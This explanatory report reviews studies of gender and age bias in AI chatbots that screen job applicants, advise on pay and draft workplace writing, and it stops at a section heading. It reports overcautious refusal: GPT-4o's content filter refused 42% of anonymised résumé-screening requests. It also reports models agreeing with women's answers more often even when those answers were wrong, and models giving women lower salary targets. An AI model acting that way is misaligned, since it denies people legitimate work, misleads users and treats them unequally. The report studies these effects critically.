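A company designing a chatbot for older people in general can test its assumptions with them. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design did this with Ami Chat, a companion chatbot with voice input, large buttons and short replies. They asked 140 people aged 60 to 89 to try it and surveyed them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026). Participants were more willing to use the chatbot if they felt able to and had enough support. But those who found it more humanlike were less willing, once the researchers had accounted for how close the interaction felt. Such a test could correct a designer's assumption that older people want a chatbot to seem as human as possible.

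## What happens when a chatbot screens job applicants?

A company can use a chatbot to write a job advertisement, question applicants, score their résumés, rank them and propose a salary. The bias can change direction between steps. In recent tests, most models slightly favour women when deciding whom to interview, but several older models propose lower pay for them. When researchers vary age, models often favour younger applicants.

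### Writing the advertisement

An advertisement can put people off applying before any screening begins. Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) wrote advertisements for administrative, retail and security jobs for *Help Really Wanted?*, using language from real ones. Stereotyped phrases about communication, physical ability or technology discouraged older people from applying, even when the phrases did not mention age. The advertisement that ChatGPT drafted for Blackham could have the same effect. An audit of the screening would miss this effect because the people deterred would not have applied.

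The wording of a job advertisement can also affect people who do apply, because a screening model usually receives the advertisement along with the résumé. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that companies can run on their own computers. Half of the 40 advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" for jobs such as Regional Director. The other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" for jobs such as Patient Care Coordinator. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a woman and to a man with otherwise identical profiles.

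| Average score | Competitive wording | Cooperative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Women scored about 0.8 points lower with the competitive advertisements. Men scored about 0.3 points lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. Women's scores still differed by 0.69 points when the researchers hid the job titles, but the difference was not significant when they showed only the titles. Changing only the job title in an advertisement would therefore probably achieve little.

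The two sets of advertisements described different kinds of work, so stereotypes about the jobs, as well as the adjectives, may have affected the models' output. The task was also more like recommending vacancies on a job board than screening applications for an employer.

### Questioning and scoring applicants

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* shows how a chatbot could combine interview answers with a résumé. The 2024 study used 801 applications for teaching jobs. For each, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded answers. The model summarized the applicant's qualifications and gave scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and whether to hire.

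Each of these inputs can contain cues about an applicant's gender or age. An applicant might mention her grandchildren in an answer, for example, and a stereotyped summary of that answer could then influence the scores. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, therefore recommends checking each stage separately, including whether software loses more information from some résumé styles than from others.

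Many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose models they have not adapted to the task, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Audits of those models are relevant to such employers, though an employer's system prompt could change the results.

### Thirteen models, one man and one woman

Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan tested thirteen models for gender bias in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, published in June 2026. They took 6,006 US postings for entry-level jobs and invented eight pairs of applicants for each, or 48,048 pairs in all. Each pair was a woman and a man with the same education, work history and age.

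The model assessed one applicant at a time. It was told to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a callback (a phone interview). The callback gap is one group's callback rate minus the other's, in percentage points. In the table, a positive gap favours men.

| Model | Pairs where only the man advanced | Pairs where only the woman advanced | Callback gap |
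|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 499 | 586 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 819 | 1,016 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 834 | 1,087 | −0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,681 | 2,008 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 |
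| GPT-4o mini | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable gap. Gemma's small gap is doubtful because it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

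How much a gap matters also depends on how many people a model advances. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all applicants (roughly 92% of the men and 90% of the women). Claude 3 Haiku advanced only 25% (roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men). The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and in US practice a value under 0.80 is a warning sign. The ratio is about 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.79 for Claude 3 Haiku.

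### Working out the gap

Each pair has four possible outcomes. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which both people advance, *b* the number in which only the man does, *c* the number in which only the woman does, and *d* the number in which neither does. With *n* pairs in total:

men's callback rate = (a + b) / n

women's callback rate = (a + c) / n

callback gap = (a + b) / n − (a + c) / n = (b − c) / n

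For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gives (1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 923 / 48,048 = 0.0192, or 1.92 percentage points.

A pair adds the same amount to both rates if both people advance, and nothing to either rate if neither does. Pairs with equal answers therefore don't show which gender the model favours, and count only towards the total, *n*. Statisticians call the remaining pairs, in which only one person advances, discordant.

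McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain how the discordant pairs split. If a model had no preference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like the toss of a coin. GPT-3.5-turbo had 2,577 discordant pairs, so about half of them, or 1,289, should have favoured men. In fact 1,750 did. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (923 − 1)² / 2,577 ≈ 330

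Subtracting 1 is a small correction needed because counts are whole numbers. If there were no preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation for a value of 330.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but eight pairs share each job posting. The researchers therefore recalculated the gap many times from random samples of whole postings. The 95% confidence interval was 1.71 to 2.13 points, so the conclusion still holds.

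A chatbot's answers can depend on applicants' names even when the overall gap between women and men is near zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different answers in 3,759 pairs, or 7.8% of the total, but those differences favored women about as often as men. Many individual applicants would probably have received a different answer under another name.

### What the gender audit leaves out

The audit covers only entry-level jobs, so it may miss stereotypes about women as managers. The researchers gave the model each job's title, employer, location and posting date, but no description of the duties. They required a one-word answer and switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers. A real screening tool might read the full advertisement, reason at length and produce a score. Because both people in each pair were the same age, the audit cannot detect age bias or a disadvantage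 specific to older women.

The newest model in the audit dates from April 2026. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), posted in July, reports on three models current at the time. Gender bias was very small and stayed small when the researchers used weaker candidates, relaxed the instructions or asked about "culture fit".

### Choosing between applicants

Employers with few places to fill must compare applicants, and comparing them can produce a different result from judging each one alone. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two matched CVs, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The models chose the woman more often. Rozado (2026) notes in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* that they treated women and men more equally when they assessed CVs one at a time.

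Rozado then had 20 models choose between a woman and a man in other decisions, such as promotions and mortgages. They picked the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. When the decision was unwelcome, such as a layoff, the split was close to even.

Most models also tended to prefer the person listed first when the decision was favourable. An employer whose software lists applicants alphabetically could therefore favour people whose names come early in the alphabet. Repeating each comparison in the opposite order would expose the problem.

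### Adding age

Bone and colleagues ran a paired audit on a similar scale that tested combinations of age and gender. They created ten vacancies for each of 76 occupations that usually require a degree, with two applicants per vacancy. One applicant appeared in eight versions, which varied by gender (woman or man), age (under 35 or over 45) and race (Black or white). For each version, they asked each model 20 times whom to interview, reversing the order of the applicants half the time.

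That makes 121,600 questions per model, compared with 96,096 in the gender audit. But many were repeats, and the 760 vacancies cover fewer hiring situations than the gender audit's 6,006 postings.

The preference for the younger version ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points across the ten chat-ready models. In six, the age gap was larger than the gender gap. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment service in which equal totals for women and men hid gaps for age and for combined groups. The US case against the screening vendor Workday includes claims about both gender and age.

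In Nemotron Nano 3, being a woman raised the callback rate by about 10 points and being older lowered it by about 5. If these effects add up, an older woman's callback rate would be about 5 points higher than a younger man's. In GLM 4, gender made almost no difference to the rate and being older lowered it by about 13 points, so under the same assumption her rate would be about 13 points lower than his.

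An extra penalty beyond that sum would be evidence of gendered ageism. Before post-training, the extra penalty for older white women was no more than about one point in any of the ten models. After post-training, Ernie 4.5 had an extra penalty of about one point for the same group.

The age gap is also hard to interpret because only the graduation date changed, so a 55-year-old might seem to have taken decades to reach the position that a 28-year-old had already reached. A model could mark the older person down for slow progress rather than for age, although an employer might not consider that fair either.

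Giving older applicants more experience on test résumés can skew the results in their favor. In *Minimal But Conditional*, models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The modest effect that remained appeared when the instructions were casual.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, used first names instead of dates to signal age. They paired a name that people associate with someone under 30 with one they associate with someone over 45, kept gender and race the same, and told six models that the candidates had identical qualifications. All six mostly chose the older-sounding names for jobs with older workforces, such as chief executive, and five mostly chose the younger-sounding names for jobs with younger workforces, such as software developer.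 An audit of only one kind of job could therefore find a consistent age preference that disappears or reverses in other jobs.

### Proposing pay

A model that favours women for interviews can still propose lower pay for them. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found this in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which draws on a 2024 master's thesis. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

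The researchers gave seven models 120 real, anonymised résumés with different names or pronouns. They asked separately how qualified each person was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired. The models also rated women as better qualified in most results, yet on average every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money.

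The largest difference was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, a gap of 11 cents. Mistral's gap across all industries was under 3 cents, so the consulting figure is an extreme case.

A larger pay test also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created female and male versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

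The résumés differed in wording as well as gender, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's, to imitate how people often describe women and men. The researchers used 300 résumés to test the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-associated wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested. The male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four of them, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

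GPT-4o mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback audit, but in the salary test its estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions of the résumés. The two tests used different résumés and instructions, so this does not prove that a single hiring process would produce both results. Still, an employer cannot infer from a test of interview decisions that a chatbot will propose fair pay.

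### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest way to try to reduce bias is to tell the model to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion and to evaluate candidates without bias. In other runs, they asked for reasons or combined the two requests. None of these prompts reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons made models less likely to hire candidates in general.

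Newer models have shown a similar problem. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under twelve women's and twelve men's names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although the difference was not significant for Llama.

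The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. The instruction made no meaningful difference overall, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of women's advantage.

Telling a chatbot to ignore an applicant's name leaves the name in the text, where it can still affect the answer. Deleting the name removes that cue, but pronouns or differences in wording may remain, as in the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied.

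Removing names can also cause technical problems. The software replaced each name with a marker, and GPT-4o's content filter then refused 42% of the requests. An employer would need to make sure that those refusals did not count as rejections.

### Why would newer models favour women?

One common explanation is that vendors overcorrected. If graders in post-training penalise answers that disadvantage women but rarely penalise the reverse, a model may learn to favour women even when two candidates are equal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that changes in post-training could explain its results. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate about overcompensation, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* mentions the same possibility. None of them tested it by comparing models before and after post-training.

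Gao, Jiang and Yan also found that models favouring women tended to favour Black applicants, but this pattern depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured white applicants and men. The correlation between the gender and race gaps is about 0.31 across all thirteen models and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. The later models therefore provide no real support for a common cause of the two gaps.

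Bone and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing models before and after post-training. Women's callback rate rose by about 1.1 points relative to men's, or 0.5 without Nemotron Nano 3, where the increase was unusually large. But the models already favoured women by about 1.9 points on average before post-training, so post-training seems to have added to the preference without creating most of it.

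The same comparison found that older applicants got fewer callbacks after post-training, so post-training did not help every group that faces discrimination. Olmo 3's developer publishes intermediate versions of the model, which let the researchers trace the increased age bias to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also did the most to improve the model's selection of applicants on their skills and background, so a vendor could not drop it without making the model worse at screening.

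Models may instead have learned to be cautious only when a test of fairness is obvious. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten newer models, including GPT-5.2. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing still followed gender stereotypes. In a related test, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. These results are consistent with models overcorrecting when they make explicit choices, but the study did not examine how the models were trained.

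The change between generations may also be less clear than it looks, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* included only one model from 2023. Gerszberg and colleagues tested other models from that period, such as Llama 2, and found that women were usually more likely to be hired. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite an earlier audit, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. GPT-3.5's preference for men in the 2026 audit may therefore have depended partly on the task or instructions. To separate those effects from a change over time, researchers would need to test several 2023 models and their successors with the same résumés and instructions.

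## What happens when workers ask a chatbot about pay and careers?

A chatbot can contribute to unequal pay even if the employer treats everyone alike. Suppose a hotel chain offers $110,000 to a woman and a man with the same qualifications, and always settles halfway between its offer and the applicant's request. If a chatbot advises her to ask for $120,000 and him to ask for $126,000, and both do, she gets $115,000 and he gets $118,000. The chain's records would show her lower request but not the advice that led to it.

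Chatbot advice can also steer women and men towards different aims. From a first name alone, a chatbot might assume that a woman wants time for a family and that a man wants to build wealth. It might then suggest that she negotiate for parental leave and that he negotiate for shares in the company. Each suggestion is sensible on its own, and neither applicant sees the other's advice.

Many people ask chatbots about pay. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) counted nearly 3 million US messages a day about wages and earnings in January and February 2026. About a quarter were calculations, such as converting an hourly wage into a yearly salary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026, and 26% of those conversations were about careers. Employees may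 ask their employer's HR chatbot similar questions, and that chatbot may have their name and date of birth on file.

### Two experiments on negotiation advice

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, October 2026) reports two experiments on the advice chatbots give before a job negotiation. The researchers changed the cues to the candidates' gender but kept their qualifications and circumstances the same.

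Study 1 consisted of 6,000 open-ended questions. To make them realistic, the researchers drew on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during courses at two US universities. The user in each question was a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The prompts gave the user's gender but little else about the person, so the model had to decide what was worth negotiating. The answers contained 139,151 suggested employment terms (about 23 per answer), such as a bonus or flexible hours. The researchers grouped similar suggestions and used the groups to draw up a list of 25 terms.

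Study 2 used that list in a more controlled test. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance to make it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked the 25 terms from most to least important.

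### Lower salary targets for women

In Study 1, describing the user as a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408. Men received the higher recommendation in all three occupations at both ages.

All four models in Study 2 also recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a callback audit, tested all of these models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that none of the three reliably favoured men.

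Across the four models, men's targets were $5,820 higher on average, but Born and colleagues caution against relying on this figure because it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the pooled gap should be close to the simple average of the four separate gaps. If so, the four gaps total about $23,280. Subtracting Claude's $15,915 leaves about $7,365, or an average of about $2,455 for each of the other three models. The pooled figure is therefore far below Claude's gap and more than double the average for the others. The fact that all four models gave men higher targets is stronger evidence than the pooled average.

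The gaps were also small to moderate compared with the ordinary variation in the answers, between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54% of the time for the smallest gap and 65% for the largest. An individual user would have little chance of noticing. But even a small difference in starting pay can grow over a career, because percentage raises build on it.

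The models also suggested wider salary ranges for men. Claude's average range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret the wider ranges as giving men more flexibility. Part of the difference could come from men's higher targets, since a model that sets its range as a percentage of the target will give a wider range when the target is higher.

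### Remote work for women, equity for men

In Study 1, women and men received similar advice about standard terms such as health and retirement benefits. The differences were larger for less common terms. Advice to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of mentions of client engagement and 61% of mentions of stock options and other equity (a share in the company's ownership). The 80% figure means that the model suggested childcare support to women four times for every time it suggested it to a man, not that it told 80% of women to ask for it.

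Study 2 measured the same tendency with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here the event is that a model ranks a term as important:

odds ratio = odds in advice to women / odds in advice to men

A value above 1 means the models gave the term higher priority for women, and a value below 1 means they gave it higher priority for men.

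| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

An odds ratio of 2.32 means that the odds are 2.32 times as high, not that something happens 2.32 times as often. Suppose a model puts remote work among its top five terms in 20% of its answers to men. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 0.58 for women, or a probability of 0.58 / 1.58, about 37%. If equity were among the top five terms in 40% of answers to men, an odds ratio of 0.61 would mean it was among them in about 29% of answers to women.

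The models gave ten of the 25 terms significantly higher priority for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues describe many of the effects as modest. Small effects can still produce a near-complete split, because 80,000 queries can reveal very small differences and a model that moves remote work up a fixed list has to move something else down.

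### Breadwinners and caregivers

To test whether the pattern matched a stereotype, the researchers asked 500 US adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with the traditional role of breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with that of caregiver). They then compared these ratings with the difference in priority, where positive values meant higher priority for men.

The rank correlation was −0.71. A rank correlation compares the order of the terms on two scales, and −1 would mean that one order is the exact reverse of the other. The negative sign means that terms people associated with caregiving tended to get lower priority for men. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but even −0.45 indicates a clear relationship. The relationship appeared in all four models.

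The ratings show that the advice follows a familiar division of roles. Born and colleagues name the training text, post-training, system prompts and the way models select their words as possible sources of this pattern, but their experiments cannot distinguish between them.

The results provide little evidence about the effect of age. The article does not report whether 45-year-olds received different advice from 35-year-olds, or whether the gap between women and men changed with age. A 58-year-old woman might get less advice about parental leave and more about retirement, but neither experiment would have detected this.

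### Earlier tests of salary advice

Older tests also found gender gaps, but of very different sizes. In June 2024, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT for their paper *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024). The prompts asked what opening salary a recent graduate joining Google should request, and varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject.

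GPT-4o recommended an average of $809 more in pay to employees who gave their pronouns as "he" than to those who gave "she". Who was asking and which version of ChatGPT they used made a much larger difference. GPT-4o recommended about $22,000 more when the employee asked than when the employer did, and the oldest and newest versions of ChatGPT differed by more than $20,000 in their advice to employees.

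A woman who leaves out her pronouns may still not get the advice a man would get. GPT-4o recommended $1,452 less to employees who gave no pronouns than to those who gave "he". It also recommended less to them than to employees who gave "she", although that difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of jobs. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what salary a user should request in Denver, Colorado. The users were applying for junior or senior posts in business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences. Some gave their sex, others their ethnicity, and others described themselves as an expatriate, migrant or refugee. The researchers repeated each question 30 times.

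The researchers found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, or 27.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold, so the models were clearly responding to the descriptions. For each model and job, the researchers made six comparisons between ethnic groups, three between types of migrant and one between women and men. Only 40 of the 400 comparisons therefore concerned gender, so the 27.8% is not a measure of gender bias. The paper does describe cases in which the models recommended substantially lower salaries for women than for men.

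The researchers also combined the descriptions that received the highest average salary recommendations into one persona, and those that received the lowest into another. A "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher recommendations than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Few people would include all those details in one question, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with memory could collect them over many conversations. The researchers did not vary age.

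TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) opens with a more dramatic example from one of the paper's authors, in which ChatGPT's o3 model told a woman to request $280,000 and a man to request $400,000. This single pair of answers, from a model that is not in the paper's results, shows that a large gap can occur but not how often.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended higher salaries for women than for men when the cues to gender came from the users' own writing. Other tests have often found lower salary targets for women, but a company cannot assume that its own chatbot will show the same bias.

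### Checking a user's work

In another test by Sorokovikova and colleagues, a user described as male or female answered a multiple-choice question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. Whenever the difference between women and men was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often, including when the answer was wrong.

An employee might enjoy such agreement, but it would leave her worse off if she had asked the chatbot to check a contract or a calculation. The chatbot would be more likely to point out the same mistake to a man. Counting unfriendly answers would miss this quality-of-service harm. The researchers suggest that badly designed training may make models more agreeable towards groups that stereotypes usually disadvantage, but they did not test this explanation.

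### Age, gender and the tone of career advice

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 requests for career advice and sent each one under eight identities, covering every combination of age (younger or older), gender (male or female) and origin (US-born or immigrant). They tested Llama 3.1 70B and an early 2024 version of GPT-4 between December 2025 and January 2026.

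Neither model refused any request, and the answers were similar in length. To compare tone, the researchers used software to score how positive the wording was, and counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", which can make advice sound less confident.

GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women, by roughly one extra hedging word in every two or three answers. Llama's answers to older immigrant women were less positive than those to younger immigrant men, with average scores of 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1.

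These results are weak evidence of bias. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight identities on four measures in both models, making 224 comparisons. At the 5% threshold, about 11 would look significant by chance. The researchers highlight the largest differences and do not correct for the number of comparisons, although they call the results exploratory.

The scores do not show an extra penalty for being both older and female either. Averaged over the US-born and immigrant versions, Llama's scores were about 0.77 for younger men, 0.69 for older men, 0.67 for younger women and 0.62 for older women. Older women had the lowest score, but being older lowered the score no more for women than for men. The test also did not examine the models' advice, and answers with the same tone could still recommend a promotion to one user and early retirement to another.

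### Serving average preferences

A defender of tailored advice could argue that the models are only predicting what people want. If women on average value flexible hours more than men do, a chatbot that lists them first for women will suit more users than one that gives everyone the same list.

Born and colleagues reply that the users in their experiments had not expressed any preferences or mentioned children. Applying a group average to such a person is what economists call statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. Preferences also depend on circumstances. The researchers cite work suggesting that women and men differ less in their preferences for family-friendly terms when they see clearly how much long-term pay they would give up.

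The argument from averages is also less useful in a conversation than in a printed leaflet, because the chatbot could ask the user which she prefers, as it could with instructions for older and younger employees. An employer that offers a career chatbot could put that question in the system prompt, although Born and colleagues did not test whether this would remove the differences.

Preferences explain the salary targets even less well, because few people want lower pay for the same job. A better defence would be that asking for a high salary is riskier for women. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they push hard. A human adviser might reasonably warn a client about that risk, but an adviser who silently lowered the number would be making the decision for her and preventing her from judging whether the risk applied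 to her employer.

Workers can leave less to the chatbot's judgment by asking for a published wage figure before asking how much to request. OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 for the official average US wage in each of many occupations, and 99.8% of its estimates were within 10% of the government's number. The test did not vary the user's gender or age, so it doesn't show that everyone would get the same answer. It also covered only national averages, which are a poor guide to what a particular employer will pay. Still, a worker can check an official wage against its source, which she can't do with a recommendation about how much to ask for.

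### Whether people follow the advice

Unequal advice affects pay only if people act on it. The best evidence that they often do is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

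Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The share was lower among people who had talked about careers, at 64.8%. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some of these answers may reflect suggestions that were easy to follow or a wish to seem cooperative. The figures are self-reported, and the study did not cover salary negotiations.

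Giving the model personal details about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The same details can also lead the model to stereotype users by gender or age.

A chatbot can also change people's plans without recommending anything specific. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a trial in which people spent ten days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in an online journal. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. They may have lost direction or usefully reconsidered, and the result does not show whether the chatbot steered women and men differently.

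Anthropic says it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Of the people seeking guidance, 22% mentioned that they had also turned to other sources, such as friends or professionals. A job seeker who also consults a colleague and a salary website may ignore the salary a chatbot suggests.

The effect also depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. A woman who would have asked for $130,000 loses if she follows advice to ask for $120,000, but one who would have accepted the first offer of $110,000 may gain, even if a man would have received better advice. To measure the effect on pay, researchers could randomly assign real job seekers to receive advice that a model wrote for a woman or for a man, then record the pay they requested and received. Born and colleagues did not measure these outcomes, and they call for research on whether the advice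 changes negotiations and careers.

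## Does the answer change with how a person writes or speaks?

A chatbot can serve women and men, or older and younger people, unequally even when nobody has mentioned gender or age. Suppose two managers at the hotel chain want the same email. One types, "Write an email to schedule the mid-year review." The other types, "Maybe we could write an email together about our mid-year review?" If the second wording tends to produce a weaker draft, and women use such wording more often than men, women will get weaker drafts on average. This can happen without the model inferring anyone's gender, and a man who writes the same way will tend to get weaker drafts too.

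Speech adds cues that are harder to hide, such as pitch, and a risk that the software mishears.

### Hedged and direct requests

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether such wording affects workplace documents. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. The hedged style used features that earlier research found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The direct style avoided these features. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all released in 2023 or 2024.

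The researchers scored the answers with standard formulas. One of them, the Flesch formula, estimates how easy a text is to read:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means the text is easier to read. Sophistication was the average word length. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and pronouns.

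Hedged requests generally got answers that were easier to read and used shorter words. The pattern was strongest for emails and job applications, while the 27 resignation letters were too few to show much. GPT-4's answers to hedged requests were also less formal, with formality scores of 60.2 against 63.1 for emails and 66.0 against 67.7 for job applications. According to the paper's abstract, answers to hedged requests were also shorter, but word count differed reliably only for GPT-4's emails.

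Politeness did not follow this pattern. Polite expressions were 7 to 60 times as dense in the hedged requests, yet GPT-4's answers to them were no more polite. The model seems to have matched its politeness to the kind of document.

### Names made less difference than style

Van Koevering and Field then told GPT-4 to sign each document with a common female or male name. The table gives the resulting differences in average scores, calculated from the paper's figures. The school grade is an estimate of the years of US schooling a reader needs to understand the document.

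| GPT-4's answers | Hedged minus direct style | Woman's minus man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications, reading ease | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| Job applications, school grade | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Emails, reading ease | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Emails, school grade | −0.3 | 0.0 |

None of the differences between names was statistically significant, although names did change the salary targets that Born and colleagues collected. Style clearly had a larger effect than the name in job applications. The difference was smaller in emails, where the name shifted reading ease by more than half as much as the style did.

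An audit of library services also found that names had little effect. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) had Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B answer emails as university or public librarians. The senders asked, for example, how to upload a résumé, and only their names indicated sex and ethnicity. Each model wrote 2,500 answers in each setting.

If a model treats women and men differently, a statistical classifier should be able to guess the sender's sex from the answer. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the 50 most frequent content words, then tested them on answers they had not seen. The classifiers reliably beat random guessing only on Llama-3.1's answers as a university librarian, where the best one was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The main clue was the greeting, because Llama-3.1 wrote "Dear" and the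 name in 66.1% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men. The classifiers found no reliable difference by ethnicity.

Wang and colleagues warn that answers with the same vocabulary can still differ in accuracy, depth or helpfulness. For example, "Upload the PDF, not the Word file" and "Upload the Word file, not the PDF" contain the same words, but at most one is right for a given employer. The audit also kept the writing style constant, so it cannot show how the models would respond to hedged requests.

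### Did the models just copy the user?

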